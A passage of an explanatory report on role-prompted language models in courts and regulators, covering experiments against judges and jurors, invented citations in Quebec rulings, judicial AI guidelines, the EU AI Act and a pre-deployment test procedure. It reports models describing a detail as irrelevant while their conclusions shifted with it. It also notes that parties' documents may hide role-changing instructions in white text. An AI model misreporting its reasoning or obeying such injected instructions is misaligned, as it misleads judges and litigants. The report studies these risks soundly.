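| Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 | 50% |

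Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or on any model. GPT-4.1 was consistent but wrong half the time, because it always chose the law of the parties' home state, which was correct in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run.

The judges' 52% combines 10 of 13 who followed the rule in Wyoming with 22 of 48 who chose the expected law in South Dakota. Posner and Saran doubt that the other 26 South Dakota judges were all wrong, because that state's standard lists several factors and the materials gave reasons to depart from the law of the home state. If they are right, Wyoming is the only clear test of rule-following. GPT-5 still did better than the judges there, but the comparison includes only 13 judges.

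Telling GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment made no difference to its decisions. Every reported version kept the judge role, so it is unknown whether GPT-5 would have done as well if simply asked which law applies.

### Whether strict rule-following is a merit

In legal theory, formalism means deciding cases by applying legal rules to the facts and disregarding everything else. By that standard, the newest models in these two experiments were better judges than the humans. Posner and Saran, who reject that conclusion, say many readers of the first paper drew it.

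Their main argument is that GPT-4o decided like the law students, and hardly anyone thinks students are better judges than experienced professionals. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a group can be less qualified overall and still be less swayed by an irrelevant fact. GPT-4o also matched the students only in its verdicts, since 63% of the students discussed policy in their reasons and GPT-4o never did.

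Formalists can cite bail decisions in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. In a 2018 study that Posner and Saran discuss, Kleinberg and colleagues found that a statistical model could have cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges did worse partly because many also weighed the seriousness of the charge, which the statute excluded. Posner and Saran reply that few legal questions depend on one measurable quantity, and that judges who depart from a statute may be preventing results the public would not accept.

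The disagreement is over whether judges depart from rules for good reasons or by mistake. The accident case contains some evidence for good reasons. Judges applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, when following the law would have meant applying it in 46%, possibly because they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. But the sample is too small to confirm a bias against the cap, and the written opinions often point to a mistake. Of the 17 South Dakota judges who chose Nebraska law when the parties' home state was Kansas, nine relied on where the parties lived after the accident, though the test is based on where they lived at the time of the accident. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions. It also mentioned the cap in seven of them, while none of the 17 judges did.

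Posner and Saran suggest that models are formalistic because their training data are full of the official account of judging, in which judges apply the law and never make it. If so, a judge prompt may lead a model to reason according to that account rather than as real judges do. This could help a user who wants to know what a rule requires but mislead one who wants to predict an actual ruling.

### Sentences compared with those of retired judges

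Sentencing often has no expected answer to compare with. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude models with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. Every model's sentences were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study concludes that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

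The lower spread is an advantage for defendants, whose punishment should not depend on which judge they get. The claim about accuracy is more doubtful, because the benchmark favours any decision-maker with little spread. Suppose five judges impose 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their mean sentence is 8 years, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always imposes 10 years differs by only 2, so it counts as more accurate than the judges even though it is always two years harsher than their mean. If the judges' mean is too high or too low, a model that matches it repeats that error in every case.

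### Mock jurors and the facts that influence them

Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, also found less spread in models than in people. They told GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as jurors and gave them an eight-page trial transcript about an alleged sexual assault, taken from an earlier experiment with human mock jurors. Different versions of the transcript changed the defendant's race, his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers and the delay in reporting to the authorities.

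| | Average probability of guilt | Standard deviation | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mock jurors | 59% | 22 to 32 points, depending on the version | 49% |
| All three models | 64% | 12 points | 21% |

The models rated guilt as more probable than people did but convicted less than half as often, so they seem to have applied a higher threshold for conviction. If the ratings followed a bell curve, people convicted when they rated the probability of guilt at about 60% or higher, and the models at about 74% or higher. A study of prosecutor or defence prompts should therefore record both the probability and the verdict, because a role could shift this threshold, as the defence role in OBJECTION may have done.

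Bias remained despite the smaller spread. The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.6 times as high for White defendants as for Black ones, and human jurors had shown a bias in the same direction. The odds were 18 times as high with five accusers as with one. Reports made after five years led to more convictions than those made after 35, whereas the delay had made little difference to human jurors.

The results also depended on whether a model saw one version of the transcript or both. In separate runs, the models rated the dentist slightly more likely to be guilty than the landscaper. When shown both versions side by side, o1 rated the landscaper more likely to be guilty, and Claude mostly refused to choose. This difference is another reason to test each role in its own session.

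Lee, Kang and Shin (2026), in *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?*, removed identifying information from murder mysteries and then added details about the characters' race, gender and relationships, which they call "personas". Relationships, especially hostile ones, disturbed the models' reasoning significantly more than race and gender, which had relatively little effect. Models often described a detail as irrelevant even though their conclusions had changed with it. In other cases the conclusion stayed right but the reasoning changed. The largest model was the most stable, but several smaller models were more stable than much larger ones.

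Some of these changes may be reasonable, since hostility can be a motive for murder. The finding is more worrying when a model is prompted to act as a prosecutor, because the prompt could lead it to look for motives, though Lee and colleagues did not test prosecutor roles in their experiment.

### Knowing the law and writing a judgment

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and lawyers who want to join it must pass an examination. The exam begins with 50 multiple-choice questions, each with three options, followed by a written part in which candidates have 120 minutes to analyse a case and draft a judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tests GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik 11B under the same conditions as the human candidates. The project began at the Public Procurement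 Office, which supports the Chamber and wanted to know whether models could help the Chamber's members.

The models scored satisfactorily on the knowledge test, but none passed the written part. Karp and colleagues report that the main problems included invented content, wrong citations of legal provisions and weak argument, even though they had built a system that searched statutes and past rulings for the models. They describe a similar pattern in earlier research on Brazil's bar examination, where models passed the multiple-choice stage but did poorly at drafting a petition.

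This gap limits what multiple-choice experiments on role prompts can show. The prompt "You are a judge" might leave a model's test score unchanged but still improve or damage the judgments it writes. Automated grading may not reliably detect such an effect, because model graders' marks for the Polish examination often differed from the official committee's. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

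### Good reasoning and correct outcomes

A newer model, GPT-5.4, wrote better-organised legal reasoning, but its reasoning did not predict whether it reached the right result. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested it on recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Given the facts and the relevant national law, the model had to write an assessment and predict whether the Court had found a violation.

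The Court decides such cases in four steps. It asks whether the state interfered with free expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. One prompt gave no guidance on these steps, another included an expert's description of them, and a third had the model derive them from the Court's official guide. Three senior law students compared each assessment with the Court's own and scored how comprehensively it covered each step.

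| Prompt | Comprehensiveness (out of 5) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's description | 4.45 | 77% |
| Steps taken from the guide | 4.22 | 77% |
| Always predicting "violation" | – | 77% |

With 22 cases, 82% is one more correct prediction than 77%, so GPT-5.4 did no better than a rule that always predicts a violation. Assessments that led to correct predictions averaged 4.27, and those that led to wrong ones averaged 4.20. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.08, but a modest link can't be ruled out because the 60 scored assessments give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.33, and many of them concern the same cases.

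In one case, Turkish prison staff had withheld photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted the restriction because checking large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages would have placed an unreasonable burden on the staff. GPT-5.4's assessments missed this practical reason. One of them also said the facts "strongly" supported a finding of unlawfulness but moved on to the next step without deciding the point, whereas the Court always reaches a firm conclusion.

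The expert's prompt improved the form of the reasoning but not the predictions, and a judge prompt could do the same. Readers who take a well-structured opinion as a sign that the result is right would then trust the model more for no good reason.

### Judgment prediction with models of 2026

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind SimCourt, tests the newest models. It examines what happens when the user leaves out important facts. For each of 432 real Chinese civil judgments, the researchers created two consultations between a client and a lawyer, one complete and one without facts that the decision depended on. The model could ask questions before predicting whether the court would grant each claim in full, in part or not at all.

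Even when models could ask questions, their judgment predictions were about 24% worse, in relative terms, for incomplete consultations than for complete ones. The next table covers the two skills they needed to avoid this. The first is telling complete consultations from incomplete ones, measured by macro-F1, which weights both kinds equally and has a maximum of 1. The second is asking at least one relevant and answerable question within two attempts.

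| Model | Telling complete from incomplete | Asked a useful question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.72 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.71 | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.70 | 69% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.65 | 69% |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.64 | 66% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.60 | 68% |

The three leading model families scored similarly, and none was reliable. LegalOne-8B, a small model for Chinese law, scored 0.68 on the first skill, higher than every large open model tested.

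Legal advice often has to be given without all the facts. In a preliminary study, people without legal training remembered and passed on 68% of a case's key details, compared with 87% for law students. When three advanced models received incomplete accounts in another preliminary test, they predicted the outcome outright 34% to 41% of the time and explicitly warned of the missing information only 4% to 7% of the time. A role prompt might affect whether a model asks for missing facts, since lawyers are expected to question clients while judges are expected to decide, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare roles.

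### How much decisions vary without a change of role

A model's answers can vary widely between identical runs, and any effect of a role prompt must exceed that variation. Posner and Saran report that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 models at temperature 0 and found that some gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions.

Posner and Saran found the same problem in the war-crimes appeal. When they repeated their 100 GPT-4o runs with the same prompts and seeds (numbers meant to fix a model's random choices), 24 decisions changed. Two independent sets of runs with the upholding rates in the first table would differ in about 20 cases, so the seeds seem to have made no difference. The changes largely cancelled out, so the overall effects of precedent and sympathy stayed about the same. But even if a prosecutor prompt changed 30 of the 100 decisions,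 that would be little evidence of a role effect, because repeating the same prompt changed almost as many.

Newer models can be much steadier. GPT-5 chose the same law in all 25 runs of each version of the accident case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were nearly as steady on the split appeals that Suttle and Lillis used. In criminal sentencing, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) found significant consistency between runs of the same model and between different models, and a strong correlation between the models' sentences and those that courts had imposed.

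The variation depends on the model and on how close the case is, so researchers need to measure it with the same model and cases they use to test the role. Many runs per case are better than two because they show how often each verdict comes up. GPT-4o upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction in 18 of 25 runs when the precedent favoured reversal. If another role were also run 25 times, the number of convictions upheld would have to fall to 10 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples.

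## Role-prompted models in courts and regulatory agencies

Courts, arbitrators and public agencies already use language models, but outsiders rarely learn what the prompts contain. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) cites Northwestern University research suggesting that 60% of US judges use AI tools in their judicial work. IBM is working with regional courts in Germany on systems for tasks ranging from case management to drafting judgments. It is not clear from either example whether a model was prompted to act as a judge, an assistant or a party's lawyer.

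### Two Quebec rulings with invented authorities

In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported that a judgment of the Superior Court of Québec cited case law that did not exist. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* reports that the judgment was for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case. The defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment cites fake decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI.

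The second ruling came from an arbitrator in a dispute over care homes. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the August 2025 award cited three non-existent court cases, a fake academic article and a non-existent arbitral award. It also cited a labour tribunal decision that did not support the point at issue. The losing side asked the Superior Court to annul the award, partly because the arbitrator had delegated some of his decision-making to AI.

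In April 2026, the court in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026) annulled the award because the use of AI had undermined the arbitration, but it rejected a separate argument about public policy. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* adds that the risks are greater when the decision-maker uses AI than when a lawyer does. One reason is that an opponent can check a lawyer's citation before the ruling, but the parties first see a judge's invented citation in the ruling itself.

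### Rules for Canadian judges

The fraud judgment helped create a sense of urgency among Quebec's judges, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). On 31 August 2026, the chief judges of the province's four levels of court signed common guidelines, the *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The courts' announcement, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), says the guidelines matter most while judges have no approved, secure AI tool.

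The guidelines are recommendations. They advise judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, assessing evidence or credibility, deciding the outcome or writing the reasons for a decision. Under strict conditions, judges may use it for chronologies of facts they have already identified, purely descriptive summaries, and searches for information in a specified document. They may also have it correct or translate their own texts, but not draft judgments.

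An optional checklist in the guidelines advises judges against using a model if their instructions to it aim to interpret facts, select the relevant ones, draw conclusions or steer the judicial reasoning, or if they are unsure whether the instructions do so. The role prompt "You are a judge. Who should win?" clearly fails this test. The prompt "You are a prosecutor. Summarise this testimony" probably fails too, because the role encourages the model to select what matters to the prosecution.

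The guidelines allow a model to report what someone said and in what order, but not to select what is relevant, decisive or credible. This distinction is hard to apply to summaries, because every summary leaves something out. Even the summaries of Swiss judgments produced without a role prompt were slightly one-sided on the facts. A chronology built from the judge's own list of facts avoids most of this problem.

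The guidelines also warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions to the model. Such an instruction could be a role prompt, such as a line of white text instructing the model to act as the claimant's lawyer.

Quebec's judicial AI guidelines list prohibitions and acceptable tasks, and explain how to verify the results. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), the lawyer Dmitry Shniger objects that they list prohibitions without telling judges how to use the technology properly, which is only partly fair. But the guidelines contain no tested prompts or error rates, so a judge who wants a neutral summary has to write their own prompt.

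The Canadian Judicial Council published its own updated guidelines on 20 October 2026. They cover federally appointed judges, including those of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal, so those judges now have two sets of rules. The next table compares the two sets, relying on Vernier (2026), *Le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*, for the Council's rules.

| Use by a judge | Quebec courts | Canadian Judicial Council |
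|---|---|---|
| Improving the language of the judge's own text | acceptable, except for draft judgments | permitted |
| Summaries | acceptable if purely descriptive and fully checked | permitted, with checking afterwards |
| Translating draft reasons | not recommended | high risk, needs independent verification |
| Finding inconsistencies in the evidence | not recommended | high risk, needs independent verification |
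| Finding the usual range of sentences or damages | not mentioned | high risk, needs independent verification |
| Assessing credibility, settling questions of law or fact, deciding guilt or sentence | not recommended | prohibited |

The Council's guidelines generally do not require judges to disclose their individual use of AI, so a litigant may never learn that the judge used a prompt or which role it assigned.

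Practice varies elsewhere in Canada. Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* reports that eleven courts said the Council's guidelines shape their judges' approach, while some others had no AI policy yet.

### A pilot project with 22 judges

The Superior Court of Québec ran a trial of AI assistants from December 2025 to March 2026. Its *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes nine assistants for tasks such as editing, translation and looking up articles of the Civil Code. Their system prompts set the permitted topics and the form of the answer, and required them to refuse requests to draft judgments, help with decisions, interpret legal texts, summarise long texts or write legal opinions.

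The pilot report is a rare official account of how a court configures language models, but its tests were small. The court's team wrote ten questions for each assistant and marked the answers itself. All five assistants that searched legal texts quoted the expected passage word for word every time. With only ten questions each, an assistant's true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%. Scores for the Criminal Code assistant ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10. The report does not compare prompts with and without a role.

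The court documented fewer than ten cases of invented information in all its tests and 893 sessions. The team counted errors it found in its own tests and errors that judges reported. The figure is probably too low, because the team could not see the judges' conversations and so could not count errors that the judges missed.

In the final survey, 84% of the 19 respondents agreed that the assistants were useful and did not undermine their professional judgment, and none reported that AI had influenced a decision. The judges had volunteered, however, and people do not always recognise or report what influences them, as the war-crimes appeal experiment suggests.

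The pilot also shows that a supplier can change a court's tool without the court's involvement. Just before the launch, the model behind the assistants changed from what the report calls GPT-4.0 to GPT-4.1. The assistants then behaved differently enough that the team retested all nine, which delayed the launch by several weeks.

### Immunity for a US judge accused of relying on AI

In August 2026, a US federal court in Nevada dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*, a lawsuit against a state judge. The plaintiff alleged that the judge had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling in his case. The plaintiff argued that a ruling made without human thought is not a "judicial act", so the immunity that normally protects judges from civil lawsuits should not apply.

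The federal court disagreed, because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute concerned a case pending before the judge, and nobody alleged that the events took place outside her chambers. It held that the judge would be immune even if the allegation were true. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who quotes the decision in Reason, points out that the court did not examine whether it was.

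The decision therefore doesn't establish that judges may delegate their rulings to a model. As Volokh notes, a litigant can still appeal in the state courts or raise the matter in disciplinary proceedings. The Nevada plaintiff had sued the judge personally, but a challenge to the ruling itself can succeed, as in Quebec, where the court annulled the arbitration award.

### Plans for the Crown Court

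In June 2026, the UK government announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases in England and Wales. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) reported that the assistants did not exist yet. Legal Futures' *AI legal assistants to help speed up work of Crown Court* quotes the ministry as saying they will support legal professionals with "routine casework, including research and case analysis". They are to be tested in controlled conditions first.

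The accounts differ on who will use the assistants. The UK government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* mentions legal professionals and staff, and describes a separate tool to help judges list trials. New Law Journal includes judges among the users.

The difference matters because an opponent can challenge a barrister's analysis in court, while an analysis written for a judge may go unchallenged. Suttle told Legal Futures that a model doing "research and case analysis" shapes human decisions even if it makes none itself.

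The Law Gazette reports that the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, wants the results of the pilot published. These should include the prompts and separate scores for prosecutors and defence lawyers. If both use the same assistant, an average score could hide that it finds more of the points that help one side.

### Regulators and triage

Unlike courts, regulators must choose which of many firms or reports to examine. The US Food and Drug Administration announced in June 2025 that it was using Elsa, a tool based on a language model, to summarise reports of side effects, speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols and identify high-priority targets for inspection. The announcement gave no error rates.

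Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, tested Llama 2 70B against its own staff in early 2024, before adopting a model. Both summarised submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know which summaries came from the model gave it 47% of the available marks and gave the staff 81%. The model is now very old, and the test did not compare different roles.

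A role prompt could plausibly affect which firms a regulator chooses to inspect. A model told "You are an enforcement officer" might flag more firms than one told "You are a compliance adviser". Suppose 50 of 1,000 firms are breaking a rule, and the enforcement role raises the share of law-abiding firms that the model flags from 10% to 15%. If inspectors visited every flagged firm, they would make about 48 more unnecessary visits.

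The opposite error, clearing a firm that is breaking the rules, is harder to notice because nobody inspects the firm and the mistake never enters the regulator's records. A regulator that uses a model for triage therefore needs to inspect a random sample of the firms the model cleared.

### What case reports can and cannot show

Most public evidence about AI in courts consists of reports of invented citations. National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) counts 249 such citations in 138 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. Seven of the decisions date from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 51 from 2026. Courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 74% of them. In 82%, the person who submitted the citations had no lawyer.

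*Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Vernier, 2026) reports that 284 Canadian judgments had noted faulty use of AI by November 2026. This count and the April count may use different definitions, so they don't show that the number of cases doubled between those months.

These reports show that such failures happen and how courts respond. An error rate can't be calculated from them, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI without incident. They also leave out invented cases that neither the judge nor the parties noticed. People without lawyers may account for a high share of the reports because they use AI more, check its output less or get caught more often.

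The larger problem with role prompts is that some errors are harder to detect than others. Anyone can spot an invented citation by looking up the case. But if a prosecutor prompt makes a model leave out a good defence argument, checking citations will not reveal the omission, because every case the model cites may be real. Researchers could learn little about slant from even a complete list of invented citations, and they would still need the prompts to compare roles.

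### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their intended use. Its list of high-risk uses includes helping a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to specific facts, as well as similar uses in arbitration and other dispute resolution. Suttle expects the classification to slow the spread of such tools in Europe.

A listed system can escape the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. It must also fit one of four descriptions:

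- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing human assessment;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exception never applies to systems that profile people. Anonymising judgments is outside the high-risk rules, since the Act's preamble lists it as an example of purely administrative support. A summary of the evidence is harder to classify because it comes before the assessment but can influence the outcome if it leaves out something important.

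A role prompt might change a system's legal status. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, the party responsible for the system's compliance. If a court gives an ordinary chatbot the system prompt "You are a judge. Apply the statute to these facts and propose a ruling.", it has arguably changed the chatbot's purpose to one on the high-risk list. The list's entry on justice does not cover a lawyer who uses the same chatbot to argue for a client, because the lawyer is not a judicial authority.

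The same entry does not cover most regulators, but others may apply, such as the one for tools that assess the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations. According to the preamble, the law enforcement category does not include tools for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities.

High-risk systems must allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing them must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust its output too much, and disregard or reverse that output. But a judge who can reject a recommendation may still not know that the supplier's hidden prompt favours one side. Effective oversight would require access to the role prompt and its test results.

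The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Courts and suppliers planning around a deadline can check the current consolidated text.

### A test to run before use

An office that wants to use a role prompt can compare it with a no-role baseline on the same cases. The procedure has five steps:

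1. Collect cases from the office's own field and in its own language, with answers on which experts agree. Where possible, use cases decided after the model's training data end, so that it cannot remember the outcome.
2. Write several versions of each role prompt and of the baseline. Change only the sentence that assigns the role, and add a placebo such as "Your name is Victor".
3. Run each version on each case several times. Start a new session every time, and use the model version, settings and search tools that staff will use.
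4. Ask for the answer and the probability that it is right, in the same form under every prompt.
5. Decide before looking at the results how large a loss is acceptable.

A small change in the tone of a role prompt can have a large effect, as it did with the defence-lawyer prompt in OBJECTION, so testing only one version of the prompt can give a misleading picture of the role.

The results should include at least four measures for each role.

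| Measure | How to report it |
|---|---|
| Answer flips | share of answers that differ from the baseline, next to the share that differ between two baseline runs |
| Errors against each side | false guilty and false not-guilty rates; for a regulator, law-abiding firms flagged and violations missed |
| Calibration | ECE for each role, and separately for each predicted verdict |
| Refusals | share of cases refused, with accuracy both including and excluding them |

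Small differences in ECE can be due to chance. If a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,130 questions, divided equally among ten confidence groups, and gets about 80% right in each group, random variation alone will produce an ECE of about 0.03. An office should therefore recalculate the difference between roles on many random resamples of the questions before concluding that one role is better calibrated.

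A confidence threshold for human review also needs to be set separately for each role.

### How many questions the test needs

The number of questions depends on two quantities. The first, d, is the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The second, δ, is the net change in accuracy that the office wants to be able to detect. The formula, which is the planning counterpart of McNemar's test, is

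n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² ÷ δ²

The formula comes from scoring each question +1 if the role corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the net change in accuracy. Its standard error is √(d ÷ n) if the role has no net effect and √((d − δ²) ÷ n) if the true net change is δ. Keeping false alarms at 5% requires a margin of 1.96 times the first standard error, and detecting a real change 80% of the time requires another 0.84 times the second. Setting δ equal to the sum of these margins and solving for n gives the formula.

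With d = 0.13 and δ = 0.03, the result is about 1,130 questions. The next table gives approximate numbers for other values.

| Share of answers whose correctness changes (d) | To detect a net change of 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 | 430 | 150 |
| 13% | 2,550 | 1,130 | 410 |
| 25% | 4,900 | 2,180 | 780 |

An unstable model therefore needs a much larger test. An office can estimate d from a trial run with a few hundred questions. Running each question several times makes its result more precise, but it isn't a substitute for adding new questions.

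These figures are for comparing one role with one baseline. Testing three roles raises the chance of at least one false alarm. A simple correction replaces 1.96 with 2.39, which raises 1,130 to about 1,510.

To measure false convictions, the office must apply the formula to innocent defendants alone. If 5% of defendants are acquitted, a random sample would need about 22,600 cases to include 1,130 acquittals. Collecting acquittals deliberately, as Jeong and Lee did with 2,121 Korean cases, is more practical. The office must then weight the results by the real share of acquittals before it reports overall accuracy or ECE.

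A non-significant result does not prove that the role is harmless. Suppose a role prompt changes the correctness of 13% of 1,130 answers, with equal gains and losses. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 2.1 percentage points to a gain of 2.1. An office that could accept a three-point loss might approve the role, but one that could accept only a one-point loss would need to test it on more questions.

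The office should repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the search tool changes. A supplier may update a model without notice, so it also makes sense to rerun a small fixed set of cases regularly to check for unexpected changes. The Superior Court's report recommends a test cycle after every platform update and treats testing as a permanent cost.

### Uses ranked by risk

The harm from a slanted answer depends on how it is used. The following table ranks four uses from lowest to highest risk.

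| Use | Effect of a one-sided role | Who can catch an error | Minimum precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting one side's argument | intended | the lawyer, the opponent and the court | check every citation and quotation |
| Finding omitted points | helpful if the model searches for both sides | the person who knows the file | test how many known points it misses |
| Advising an official | can shift the decision unnoticed | the official, if they check the sources | full test, and the official forms a view first |
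| Deciding | becomes the outcome | only an appeal or review body | do not use |

An advocate's role is best suited to drafting for one side, because readers know the text is one-sided. This use is riskier when the user can't check the draft. A person without a lawyer may not recognise an invented case, and may take a confident draft as a sign that they will win.

A reviewer can check a draft for omissions by asking the model what is missing, first in the role of prosecutor and then in the role of defence lawyer. A bad suggestion wastes some time, but the greater danger is that the reviewer stops looking when the model finds nothing. Before relying on this method, an office can remove known points from finished files and count how many the model finds. For judges in Canada, however, using a model to search for inconsistencies in the evidence is either discouraged or subject to independent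 verification.

Advice to an official carries more risk because its source appears neutral. Under the Quebec checklist, judges should form their own analysis before consulting the tool and keep a record of that analysis. Such records can also later show how often officials changed their views after reading the model's answer, and in whose favour.

Some services fall between advice and decision. The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitration service in 2026, and Suttle quotes its chief technology officer saying the idea is to "let the AI lead" while a human reviews and validates the output. Whether this counts as advice depends on how often the human corrects the model. The association could find out by planting errors in test drafts, with half the errors favouring each party, and counting how many the reviewers catch.
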